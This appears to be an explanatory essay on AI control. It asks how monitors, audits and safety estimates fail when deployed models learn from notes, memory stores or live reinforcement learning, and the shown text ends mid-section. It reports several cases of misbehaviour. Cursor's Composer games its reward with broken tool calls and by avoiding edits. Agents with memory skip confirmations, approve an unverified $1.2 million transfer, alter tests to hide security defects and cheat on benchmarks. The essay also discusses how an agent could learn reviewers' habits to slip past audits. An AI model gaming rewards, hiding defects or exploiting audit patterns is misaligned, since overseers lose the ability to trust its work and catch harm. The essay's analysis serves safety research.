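# AI control when the untrusted model learns during deployment

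## What AI control estimates, and the assumption that the model is fixed

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Practitioners monitor the system's work, check some of it closely, and restrict what the system can access. Control differs from alignment, which is the effort to give a model good intentions. Control researchers suppose that a model would sabotage the company that runs it and ask how much damage it could do, while alignment researchers ask whether it would attempt sabotage at all.

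AI control research often produces a safety estimate, which is a stated probability that harm gets through the safeguards over a given deployment. Researchers test the model and its safeguards, then project the results forward. The projection holds only if the model continues to behave during deployment as it did in testing. That used to be close to true, because developers froze a model before releasing it and each conversation started with no memory of earlier ones. Many deployed models now keep notes between tasks, and some continue to learn from live use. How much this weakens a control argument depends on the assumptions behind the estimate.

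### Control and good intentions

The split between control and alignment is now fairly conventional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has one chapter on building trustworthy systems and another on control. The control chapter covers the tools for a system already in use.

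Companies' own safety cases contain both kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Part of the case rests on evidence about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The report argues that training gave the model little incentive to form dangerous goals, and that simulated scenarios, study of its internals and monitored early use revealed none. A separate part concerns safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring, human review of code and limits on outgoing network traffic. These would still be obstacles to sabotage if the evidence about the model's goals turned out to be wrong.

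Each part's contribution depends on the threat. For a model that quietly and repeatedly does poor work on safety research, Anthropic counts the model's apparent lack of bad intent as strong protection and monitoring as weak protection, since each lapse looks like an ordinary mistake. For a few well-chosen acts of sabotage, it rates both as moderate. The company's overall verdict therefore depends on alignment and control together. A pure control argument can't use the evidence of good intentions, which makes it harder to make but more informative if it succeeds.

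*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, assesses whether AI agents have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. Control mainly reduces opportunity. METR looked at agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and judged that they plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust, but METR expected that to change within months.

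### The parts of a control set-up

An untrusted model is a capable model treated as if it might have bad intentions, whether or not there is evidence that it does. A control protocol is the set of rules for monitoring, auditing and restricting its work.

A monitor is a person or program that scores the model's actions for signs of harm. At the large AI companies, it is often another AI model. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which the monitor reads transcripts of what an agent did and flags the suspicious ones, then human reviewers judge those and decide what to do. Because this monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, it can discover harm and help stop the next attempt, but it can't prevent the action it flags.

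An audit is a costly, close check of a chosen piece of the model's work, usually by people. An episode is one task or session and counts as one trial in a safety estimate.

A red team is a group of people or models that plays the attacker to measure how well a safeguard works. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic and was told to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

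Suppose a company runs a coding agent that does 1,000 tasks a month. A monitor scores every task, and people have time to audit 20 of them. If they picked those 20 at random, any one harmful task would have a 2% chance of being audited, so catching harmful tasks depends almost entirely on how well the monitor's scores distinguish them from harmless ones.

The shortage of human attention in this example is realistic. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline passes about 50 transcripts a week to human researchers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post commenting on the company's second such report. The example assumes broader monitoring than Anthropic has, though. Anthropic's monitors cover some common agent traffic completely, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tool use and about 0.02% of the remainder.

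### From test results to a safety estimate

The obvious way to estimate harm is to count how often the model does something harmful on test tasks, but this takes many tests to rule out low rates of harm. Suppose the coding agent completes 300 test tasks without doing anything harmful. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result can't rule out a true rate of about 1% per task, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At 1,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate means about ten harmful tasks a month.

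A model that chose when to misbehave would be even harder to catch this way. Anthropic ran an evaluation of that ability, in which the model tries to misbehave rarely enough to go unseen in testing but often enough to do so at least once in a longer deployment. The company concluded that it had not drawn out the model's full ability, and put little trust in the result.

Control researchers measure what happens when the model attacks, without estimating how often it would. A red team supplies the attacks, often as made-up transcripts of harmful work, and the researchers count how many get past the safeguards.

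In the coding agent example, suppose the red team writes 200 attack transcripts (the numbers are invented). The monitor scores 180 of them, or 90%, high enough to get one of the month's 20 audits. The auditors recognise 171 of those 180, or 95%, as harmful. The chance of catching an attack is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the chance of missing it is 0.145.

The next step is to multiply up to the length of the deployment. If the agent attacks in *k* of its 1,000 tasks, the chance that at least one attack gets through is

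$$1 - 0.855^k.$$

The chance that at least one attack succeeds during the month is 14.5% if the agent attacks once and about 79% if it attacks ten times (ignoring the fact that ten attacks would compete for the same 20 audits). But the auditors are nearly certain to catch at least one of the ten, with probability $1 - 0.145^{10}$, and a company that catches its agent attacking would presumably not carry on as before. If it shuts the agent down at the first catch, and does so before the next attack, the chance that any attack succeeds falls back to 14.5%, because the agent can attack a second time only if its first attack succeeded.

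Much of the reassurance in real safety cases comes from this second calculation. Anthropic argues that a handful of clearly detected attempts could lead it to pull a model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. For some threats, it expects that catching even a low percentage of attempts would be enough. The arithmetic supports this when the harm takes many steps. If a catastrophe needed 50 separate undetected acts, a safeguard with a 10% chance of catching each one would miss the whole series only about 0.5% of the time.

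Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job, and the model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model of similar skill with a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught. An 18% success rate justifies the word "overwhelmingly" only when multiplied over several attempts. Five successes in a row would happen about 0.02% of the time, provided each attempt is a separate trial with the same odds. The 18% is itself uncertain. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR expects that further training could draw out higher scores, but also reports learning from Anthropic that the experiment had flaws which probably made the model look more capable than it was.

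Outsiders rarely have the figures to do even the first multiplication for a real company. GovAI found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag made-up attacks but not how many of those flagged attacks reach a human. The two figures can differ because later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, but if employees notice only the obvious cases, this is little evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones. GovAI asks companies to publish the missing rates, along with the share of work they monitor and the delay between an attack and its discovery.

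The share of work the monitor reads and the time discovery takes both matter a great deal. Where the monitor reads 0.2% of the work, a catch rate of 85.5% on what it reads falls to about 0.17% for that traffic as a whole. If discovery takes a week, the agent can make many attempts before the first catch stops it. GovAI adds that the made-up attacks must resemble the ones a real attacker would choose, which no formula can ensure.

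### What the fixed-model assumption contains

The fixed-model assumption is that the deployed model behaves as the tested model did, whatever it has experienced since. It combines several claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true.

One assumption is that the model chooses its actions by the same rule in every episode. Given the same task and material in June as in January, the odds of each response should be the same. Its answers can still vary, and it can be safer on some tasks than on others. A fixed model may behave well on 999 tasks and badly on the one that contains an unusual trigger, and Anthropic explicitly allows for rare misbehaviour of that sort. But if the rule changes, the 200 test attacks may no longer show how the model would attack.

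The assumption also means that no information passes from one episode to another, so the agent working on task 600 doesn't know what happened in task 599. Analysts can therefore treat attacks as separate trials and multiply their probabilities. The assumption also limits how ambitious an attack can be, because any plan has to begin and end within one episode.

The assumption that the model is fixed was never quite true, because a coding agent writes code that later sessions read. Anthropic argues that such channels carry plain text, which people and monitors see. If a large piece of dangerous information spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, a human operator would probably come across it. That seems right for elaborate plans, which the company mostly has in mind, but the argument is less reassuring for small facts. A one-line note about which kinds of task reviewers tend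 to check might look like ordinary advice to a colleague.

Finally, assuming that the model is fixed means assuming that it learns nothing about the safeguards while it works. A catch rate of 85.5% applies to a particular attacker, monitor and set of audits. If the attacker had a record of last month's audits, the same safeguards might catch a different share. A frozen model with no memory can't find out how its own last attempt went, but it can still know a good deal about monitoring in general from its training data. Developers worry about this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept certain weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version so that they would not end up in search indexes or training sets.

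### Why the assumption was reasonable

For most of the history of deployed language models, the fixed-model assumption was roughly accurate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer freezes the weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets), conversations with users don't change them. The model that a government institute tests is meant to be the one the developer releases, so the results stay valid until the next version, when the testers start again.

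Under those conditions, an attacking model may be clever, but it cannot learn from earlier attempts. If auditors catch it on Monday, the copy that runs on Tuesday has no memory of this and is as likely as before to make the same mistake. Researchers can run the same frozen model hundreds of times in a laboratory and use the results to estimate how it will behave in deployment, which they could not do with a human employee.

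A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, whether or not it is frozen. METR doubted parts of Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason, which weakens evidence about intentions most of all. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. (Later in 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.) Weeks of use without a major incident are sensible evidence about a frozen model, but weaker evidence about the future behavior of a model that was learning during those weeks.

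Developers already accept that a changed model needs new evidence. Whenever Anthropic widely deploys a newly fine-tuned (further trained) model, it treats its assessment as open to doubt and would want to repeat at least part of the testing, because even a little fine-tuning can alter a model's alignment considerably. It exempts small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation, provided there is good reason to expect no important change in behaviour. This rule suits models released as separate versions, but it is much less clear what it would require for a model that is updated slightly every hour. Each update might qualify as a small patch even if the updates together amounted to a new model.

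An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar point with a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its users are working with a model that nobody evaluated. The essay treats memory as a separate, easier problem because looking up a stored note doesn't change the weights and people can delete a harmful note. That distinction is fair for the essay's question of when a test of a model's abilities goes out of date, but a control estimate has to account for memory too. A coding agent with frozen weights and a notes file can carry information from task 599 to task 600. Some of that information may concern the audits, so the estimate could be wrong even if the weights are exactly the ones that were tested.

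## How a deployed model learns, and from what

A notes file is one of several ways a deployed model can carry experience forward. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts these ways into levels by where the experience is stored. The paper defines continual learning as a system's automatic adaptation to experience after its release. This excludes new versions and one-off fine-tuning, because in those cases somebody decides to change the model.

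### The levels and the formula behind them

A frozen system retains nothing from one message to the next. A system that learns in context (level CL1) accumulates information over the turns of a session and loses it when the session ends. A storage-based system (CL2) also writes to an external store, such as a notes file or a database, which it can read in later sessions. In a parameter-based system (CL3), experience changes the system's parameters, usually the model's weights.

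"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. An ordinary chatbot with fixed weights is a CL1 system, because its tenth answer depends on the previous nine. This doesn't affect a safety estimate that counts each session as one trial, because the model retains nothing between sessions. But a coding agent's session can cover many tasks. If a reviewer rejects the third of fifty, the agent does the remaining forty-seven with that rejection in its context. The tasks are then not independent trials, even though the agent retains nothing after the session.

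The formal version puts everything the system carries with it into a single variable. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state at turn $t$ of session $s$. It can include earlier messages, stored memories and weights. Given an input $x_{s,t}$, the system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$y_{s,t} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}).$$

After the turn, an update mechanism turns the old state, the input, the output and any feedback $r_{s,t}$ from the environment into a new state. Writing $U$ for that mechanism,

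$$z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}, y_{s,t}, r_{s,t}).$$

In a frozen system the state never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$, as the fixed-model assumption requires. In the other systems the probability of each output can change. The 85.5% catch rate in the coding agent example was measured at $z_{0,0}$. It might be higher or lower at a later state, and the only way to find out is to measure it there.

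A model's outputs also affect its later inputs. A user reacts to its answer, or an agent chooses its next input by picking which tool to call. An agent could therefore deliberately test how reviewers respond to an action by taking it.

Because $z$ is too large to examine directly, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest summarising it in a behavioural profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do. They treat individual facts, such as a memorised password-like key, separately because a fact matters only in particular situations. In control work, those facts deserve at least as much attention as the profile. For example, a model that learned that reviewers rarely open changes to the test files could score exactly as before on every test of skill and honesty while becoming much harder to catch.

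The levels differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to oversee the model:

| Level | How soon experience changes behaviour | Who can read the change | How to undo it | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never | Nothing to read | Nothing to undo | All copies behave alike |
| In context | At the next turn | Anyone with the transcript | End the session | Normally one user's session |
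| External store | When the model next reads the new entry | Anyone with access, if it is text | Edit or delete the entry | One user, a team or every copy |
| Weights | After the next update, which may be hours away | Nobody, directly | Restore older weights | Every copy that runs the new weights |

The entry on reading an external store assumes that the store holds text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes activation memory, in which a system saves the model's internal numerical states instead of words. A company can keep these states on disk like any other file, but only the model that produced them can use them, and people can't easily inspect them or edit individual facts. A safety case that relies on someone reading the memory therefore has to show that the memory is text.

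Undoing what a model has learned can mean restoring an old checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) or removing one harmful lesson while keeping the rest. Restoring a checkpoint loses everything the model has learned since, good and bad. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from the weights. Removing one from a text store is easy if someone knows which entry to delete, but finding that entry can get harder over time because systems that summarise and merge their notes may overwrite the record the lesson came from.

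### What is in use in late 2026

Most deployed systems that learn between sessions keep their weights fixed and save information in a separate store. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking things up in a separate database. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that the field still treated continual learning largely as managing context, the text in the model's input.

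The stores have become more elaborate, though. Anthropic's Claude can take notes as it works, and a process the company calls dreaming reviews them between sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that article, reports that the process rereads session logs, rewrites notes that turn out to be wrong and links related notes. It also selects the most valuable notes to load at the start of new sessions. Claude can therefore receive a lesson without searching for it, in wording that comes from dreaming rather than from any earlier session.

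Newer models are also much better at deciding what to keep. In one of Anthropic's tests, models kept notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, recording battles, items and characters indiscriminately, and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of strategy, plans and rules it had checked, and won four badges. Having fewer files to read makes human oversight easier. But a model that can work out and verify a game's hidden rules from its own failures could presumably learn its reviewers' habits in a similar way.

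When Anthropic introduced dreaming for its Managed Agents service, it let developers choose whether to apply memory updates automatically or review them first, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*. Dreaming can look for patterns across many sessions and several agents, so an automatic update may spread what one agent learned to others without anyone having seen it.

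Learning through weights is much rarer in live products. In Google's prototype Hope, different parts of the network update at different speeds, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* predicts that future systems will store some lessons as text and others as weights, depending on which is more efficient. The best-documented commercial case of weight updates from live use is a code editor.

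### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. The first model it trained on live use was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Cursor used reinforcement learning (RL), which gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

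$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. Nobody has to tell the model which suggestions are bad, because it can learn where to draw the line from acceptances and rejections alone. The real reward was more complicated, but it worked: the new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In March 2026, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026), Cursor published an account of a similar approach for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

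1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and software in the editor turns their responses into signals.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions and distils them into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
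5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor moves quickly because this kind of training works best on data from the same version of the model that it is updating. Training on data from older versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which compare results between users given different versions. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor has since replaced the model twice. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks at cheaper* (2026) reported the launch of Composer 2.5 in May.

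Human review takes much longer than five hours. With a new checkpoint every five hours, up to 33 could go live in a week, so by the end of a week-long audit, users would no longer have the model being audited.

Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by deliberately sending a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

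An example with invented numbers shows how training can favor broken calls. Suppose Composer solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call brings no reward or penalty. Training therefore shifts probability from the honest attempt to other outputs, including the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

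The other flaw was subtler. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking a clarifying question, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never shifted back in favour of editing, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

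Neither behaviour requires bad intentions. Ordinary training in a live product led the model to exploit gaps in the scoring. Jackson and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this. They argue that cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. That seems right for faults that users notice, such as an agent that has stopped editing, but it is less convincing for a subtle security hole in code that runs. The user would probably keep that edit, and a model rewarded for kept edits would be rewarded for the security hole.

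### A frozen model that learns from feedback

A model can also improve from feedback on its work without changing its weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, paired models with a shared memory store called Spark, which their own company makes. The models played a bank's customer service agent in 97 simulated tasks and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. The models tried each task four times, each in a new conversation with a simulated customer, so only the store could carry information between attempts.

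The store started empty, and the agent could write to it only after a conversation ended. The agent then received feedback, reflected on what had happened and wrote down a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, the feedback was a single bit, right or wrong, so after a failure the agent could record only what to avoid. In another, the feedback after a failure also included the correct sequence of actions.

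The open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts without memory, 10.3% with right-or-wrong verdicts, and 17.0% with corrections. On the first attempt, when the memory was empty, success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. The agent that received corrections solved 9 tasks on that attempt and 23 on the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded in 24.8% of its attempts without memory and 39.7% with corrections.

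The figure of 2.6 times is easy to overinterpret, because the baseline was very low, the agent repeated the same tasks, the corrections were always right (unlike those in most workplaces), and each condition ran only once. The smaller gain from verdicts alone, 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2), is probably more relevant to control, because an audit may return only pass or fail. A model with fixed weights learned something from one bit per episode, though not much in four attempts.

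Tablan and colleagues then froze the stores and swapped them between the models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read the notes Claude Sonnet 5 had made from corrections, well above its rate with its own notes. Sonnet also improved with Mistral's notes, to 31.4%. So a company that replaced a model it distrusted but kept the notes might pass on much of what the old model had learned to its replacement.

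Spark has an automatic filter that rejects malicious content, and no person curated the notes in these experiments. Such a filter would probably let through an innocent-looking note about reviewers' habits.

### Which signals from oversight reach the model

Cursor's users and the simulated bank gave feedback to get better work from the models. People who oversee a model to prevent harm produce much the same kinds of feedback, often without meaning to.

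A blocked action gives the model the most immediate feedback. When a safeguard stops a command, the agent normally gets an error message so that it can carry on with the task, and that message is in its context at the next turn. It can try a variation straight away, or make a note that commands of this type fail. A company could hide the reason for the block, but hiding the block itself is harder, since the agent can often check whether the command worked, for example by looking for a file it tried to delete.

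A reviewer who corrects a suspicious piece of code and explains the problem shows the model what attracted attention and what would have been acceptable. Companies already collect corrections for training. Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for retraining specialised models, advertises a product that turns people's edits to a customer service agent's replies into preference data and treats a reopened support ticket as a negative outcome.

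A rejection without an explanation is closer to the single bit in the bank experiment. The agent can also learn from acceptance. If flawed code goes through without comment, the agent has evidence that work of that kind can pass, whether or not anybody looked at the code.

Rewards turn any of these signals into a number that training can use, so audit results can enter training without anyone having decided to train on them. Suppose a company rewards edits that remain in the codebase, one of the things Cursor measures in its A/B tests. If auditors remove the harmful edits they find, those edits earn no reward, and the reward now depends on the audit results. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if an agent sees how a monitor scores its outputs and learns from the scores, this in effect trains it to get past the monitor.

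Leaving examples out of the training data can also shape a model's behaviour, as Composer's broken tool calls show. A company might drop every episode that its auditors flag, to avoid teaching the model about audits. Suppose the agent has tried two kinds of harmful shortcut 100 times each, and the auditors catch the first kind 90 times and the second 40 times. The remaining data contain 10 examples of the first and 60 of the second, all of which seem to have gone well. Training that rewards each example equally will favour the shortcut that auditors miss more often, even though the data contain no audit verdicts. Deleting the flagged episodes is therefore not enough to withhold the auditors' feedback from the model.

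### Whether stored memory counts as learning

Researchers disagree about whether a model with fixed weights and a notes file is learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it isn't, because continual learning means a change in the weights. Transformer agrees, and compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Pacchiardi and colleagues count storage as its own level of continual learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also accepts that memory can be a form of learning, but would judge it by whether the agent's later actions improve.

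This is partly a difference of purpose. Fazl Barez, who wrote the Oxford post, also co-wrote Pacchiardi's paper. The post is about when tests go out of date, but even for that purpose the narrow definition fits the bank experiment poorly. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory, and a test of the model without its notes would have missed all 22 of these successes.

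The definition of learning determines who has to produce evidence. Under the narrow definition, a company that keeps its model's weights fixed can say that the model doesn't learn in deployment and that the original safety estimate still holds. Under the broad one, the company has to show how the model's stored notes affect that estimate. The broad definition is better for control because a note can pass on information about audits, just as a change in the weights can. A note may even do so better, since the model can look up the exact detail.

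The distinction between notes and weights matters more once something has gone wrong. The coding assistant in the Oxford post also learns from users who object when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of conversations the assistant comes to refuse less. No attack caused this change, and there is no single update that an engineer could find and reverse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* identifies such updates as the most worrying, because people can't read them and they can take a model arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested.

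If the weights are fixed, deleting the whole store restores exactly the model that was tested, but a company may be reluctant to do this when the agent's improvement also came from the store. Deleting the store also doesn't remove anything the agent has already written elsewhere, such as a comment in the company's code that the agent will read in tomorrow's session.

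## Experiments on models before and after they learn

Researchers can also use an agent's memory store to find out whether learning changes its behaviour. They give the same model the same task with its memory and without it. A model's answers vary from run to run anyway, but if a difference persists over many runs, it must come from the memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends matched comparisons of this kind. If $z$ is the agent's current state, $z_{0,0}$ the state that the developer tested and $x$ a task, the quantity of interest is

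$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{harm} \mid z, x) - P(\text{harm} \mid z_{0,0}, x).$$

Under the fixed-model assumption, $\Delta(x)$ is zero for every task.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of an agent before and after it learned. They had a coding agent built on the open-weights model Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights hadn't changed, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing.

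### Notes from harmless chores

Control mostly concerns harm that nobody asked for. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harm in six frontier models, five from Anthropic and one, GPT-5.6, from OpenAI. Each model first did a harmless job for a scripted user. It then got a different job in a new session, with either a transcript of the earlier session, a note it had written about that session, or no memory.

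In one experiment the harmless job was a small coding chore, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent finished the job and wrote its note. The later jobs came from 200 scenarios, half about software and half about everyday matters such as housing and immigration. In each, an agent that looked around would find a reason to check with the user before acting. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later jobs at 9.

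After one deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. A later task required it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

In another 100 scenarios, the agent had no user to ask but could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. The notes made the models skip these checks too, although the user had only asked not to be interrupted. Across both sets, the notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe action from under 1% to between 66% and 81%, depending on the type of task.

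Liang and colleagues also had the models repair out-of-date software tests. In ten sessions, the code was correct, the agent couldn't edit it, and the right fix was to update the test. In 50 new cases that followed, the code was broken and the test was correct, so the agent should have left the test failing and reported the fault. Instead, agents with notes often changed the test so that it passed, which hid the defect.

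The table gives the results for the five Claude models. The unsafe-action columns cover the 200 scenarios with a user to ask.

| Model | Unsafe action, no memory | With transcript | With own note | Hid a defect, no memory | With transcript | With own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
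| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.6 hid defects in 36% of episodes without memory and 96% with notes. Fable 5 was by far the least affected, though a safety classifier stopped 39% of its sessions with notes, and the researchers counted those as not hiding the defect. Its rate is still low, at 8.7%, when the stopped sessions are excluded.

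These results contradict the fixed-model assumption. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example runs on Sonnet 5, has no bad intentions, and encounters ten such broken safeguards in a month. At the measured rates, it would hide on average about 0.3 of them without memory and about eight with notes from ten routine repairs.

The defects were serious, and in 27 of the 50 cases they weakened access control, user sessions, cryptography or network policy. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to anybody with an unknown role. Across the five Claude models, agents with notes hid that defect in 33 of 60 episodes, and agents without memory hid it in none of 15. The changes would also be easy to miss in an audit. In 79% of the altered tests, the agent had changed only the test's expected answer, as it had correctly done before, so a search for deleted tests would not find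 those changes.

The percentages are less certain than the number of episodes suggests. Each model's 600 episodes with notes used only six different notes, so one unusually bad note could affect 100 episodes. This may be why the share of defects Opus 4.8 hid rose and then fell, from 8% after five repair sessions to 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. For Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, a single session raised the rate above 50%.

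Liang and colleagues then used *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. With notes from the repair sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs, up from 29%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. The effect on Fable 5, the strongest Claude model tested, is unclear. Its rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%, but those figures include runs that the researchers stopped at 300 messages and counted as honest. Among runs that finished, the rate rose from 22% to 34%, but the notes also affected which runs finished, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

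Memory also affected how the models reviewed work. After a user complained that lenient feedback had let mistakes through, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that raised the share of sound arguments it found fault with from about 1% to 60%. After users asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. The experiment didn't test monitors, but it gives a reason to remeasure the catch rate of any monitor model that keeps notes. A monitor that started flagging half of all harmless work would also quickly use up the 20 monthly audits.

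### Writing the memory and acting on it

A harmless session can lead to a harmful one in two ways. The agent may write a note that is too broad, turning permission to skip one confirmation into a general rule. Or it may write an accurate note and later apply it where it doesn't belong.

Comparing notes with transcripts helps separate errors in what the agent writes down from errors in how it acts on what it wrote. A transcript records what happened, including the small task that the user was talking about, so it can't contain an overly broad rule. Sonnet 4.6 still acted unsafely 33% of the time with transcripts, so the fault there must lie in how it acted on them. It did worst on tasks where it had to apply a batch of decisions marked as already reviewed, one of which was wrong. On those tasks it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note.

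Hiding defects depended much more on the model writing its own notes. Sonnet 5 hid 82% of defects when it had its notes but under 1% when it had transcripts of the same sessions. Transcripts raised the rate only for Sonnet 4.6.

A judge model compared 599 permission notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes broader. Liang and colleagues found that better notes would not solve the problem, since even those with a relatively narrow scope led to unsafe action in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote a general rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still caused harm in most of the experiments.

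This weakens one of the main advantages of text memory over weights, that people can read it. A reviewer could read every note, find nothing alarming and still have little idea what the agent will do with them. Reading notes one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent recalled them together.

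Liang and colleagues chose later tasks to which the memories didn't apply, so a company can't use their rates to estimate how often this would happen in normal use. Each agent also had a single short memory that loaded automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have thousands of entries and retrieve only a few.

### Separating memory from changes in the work

Longer histories make it harder to identify the cause of a change. If an agent's error rate rises over six months, the cause may be its memory or more difficult work.

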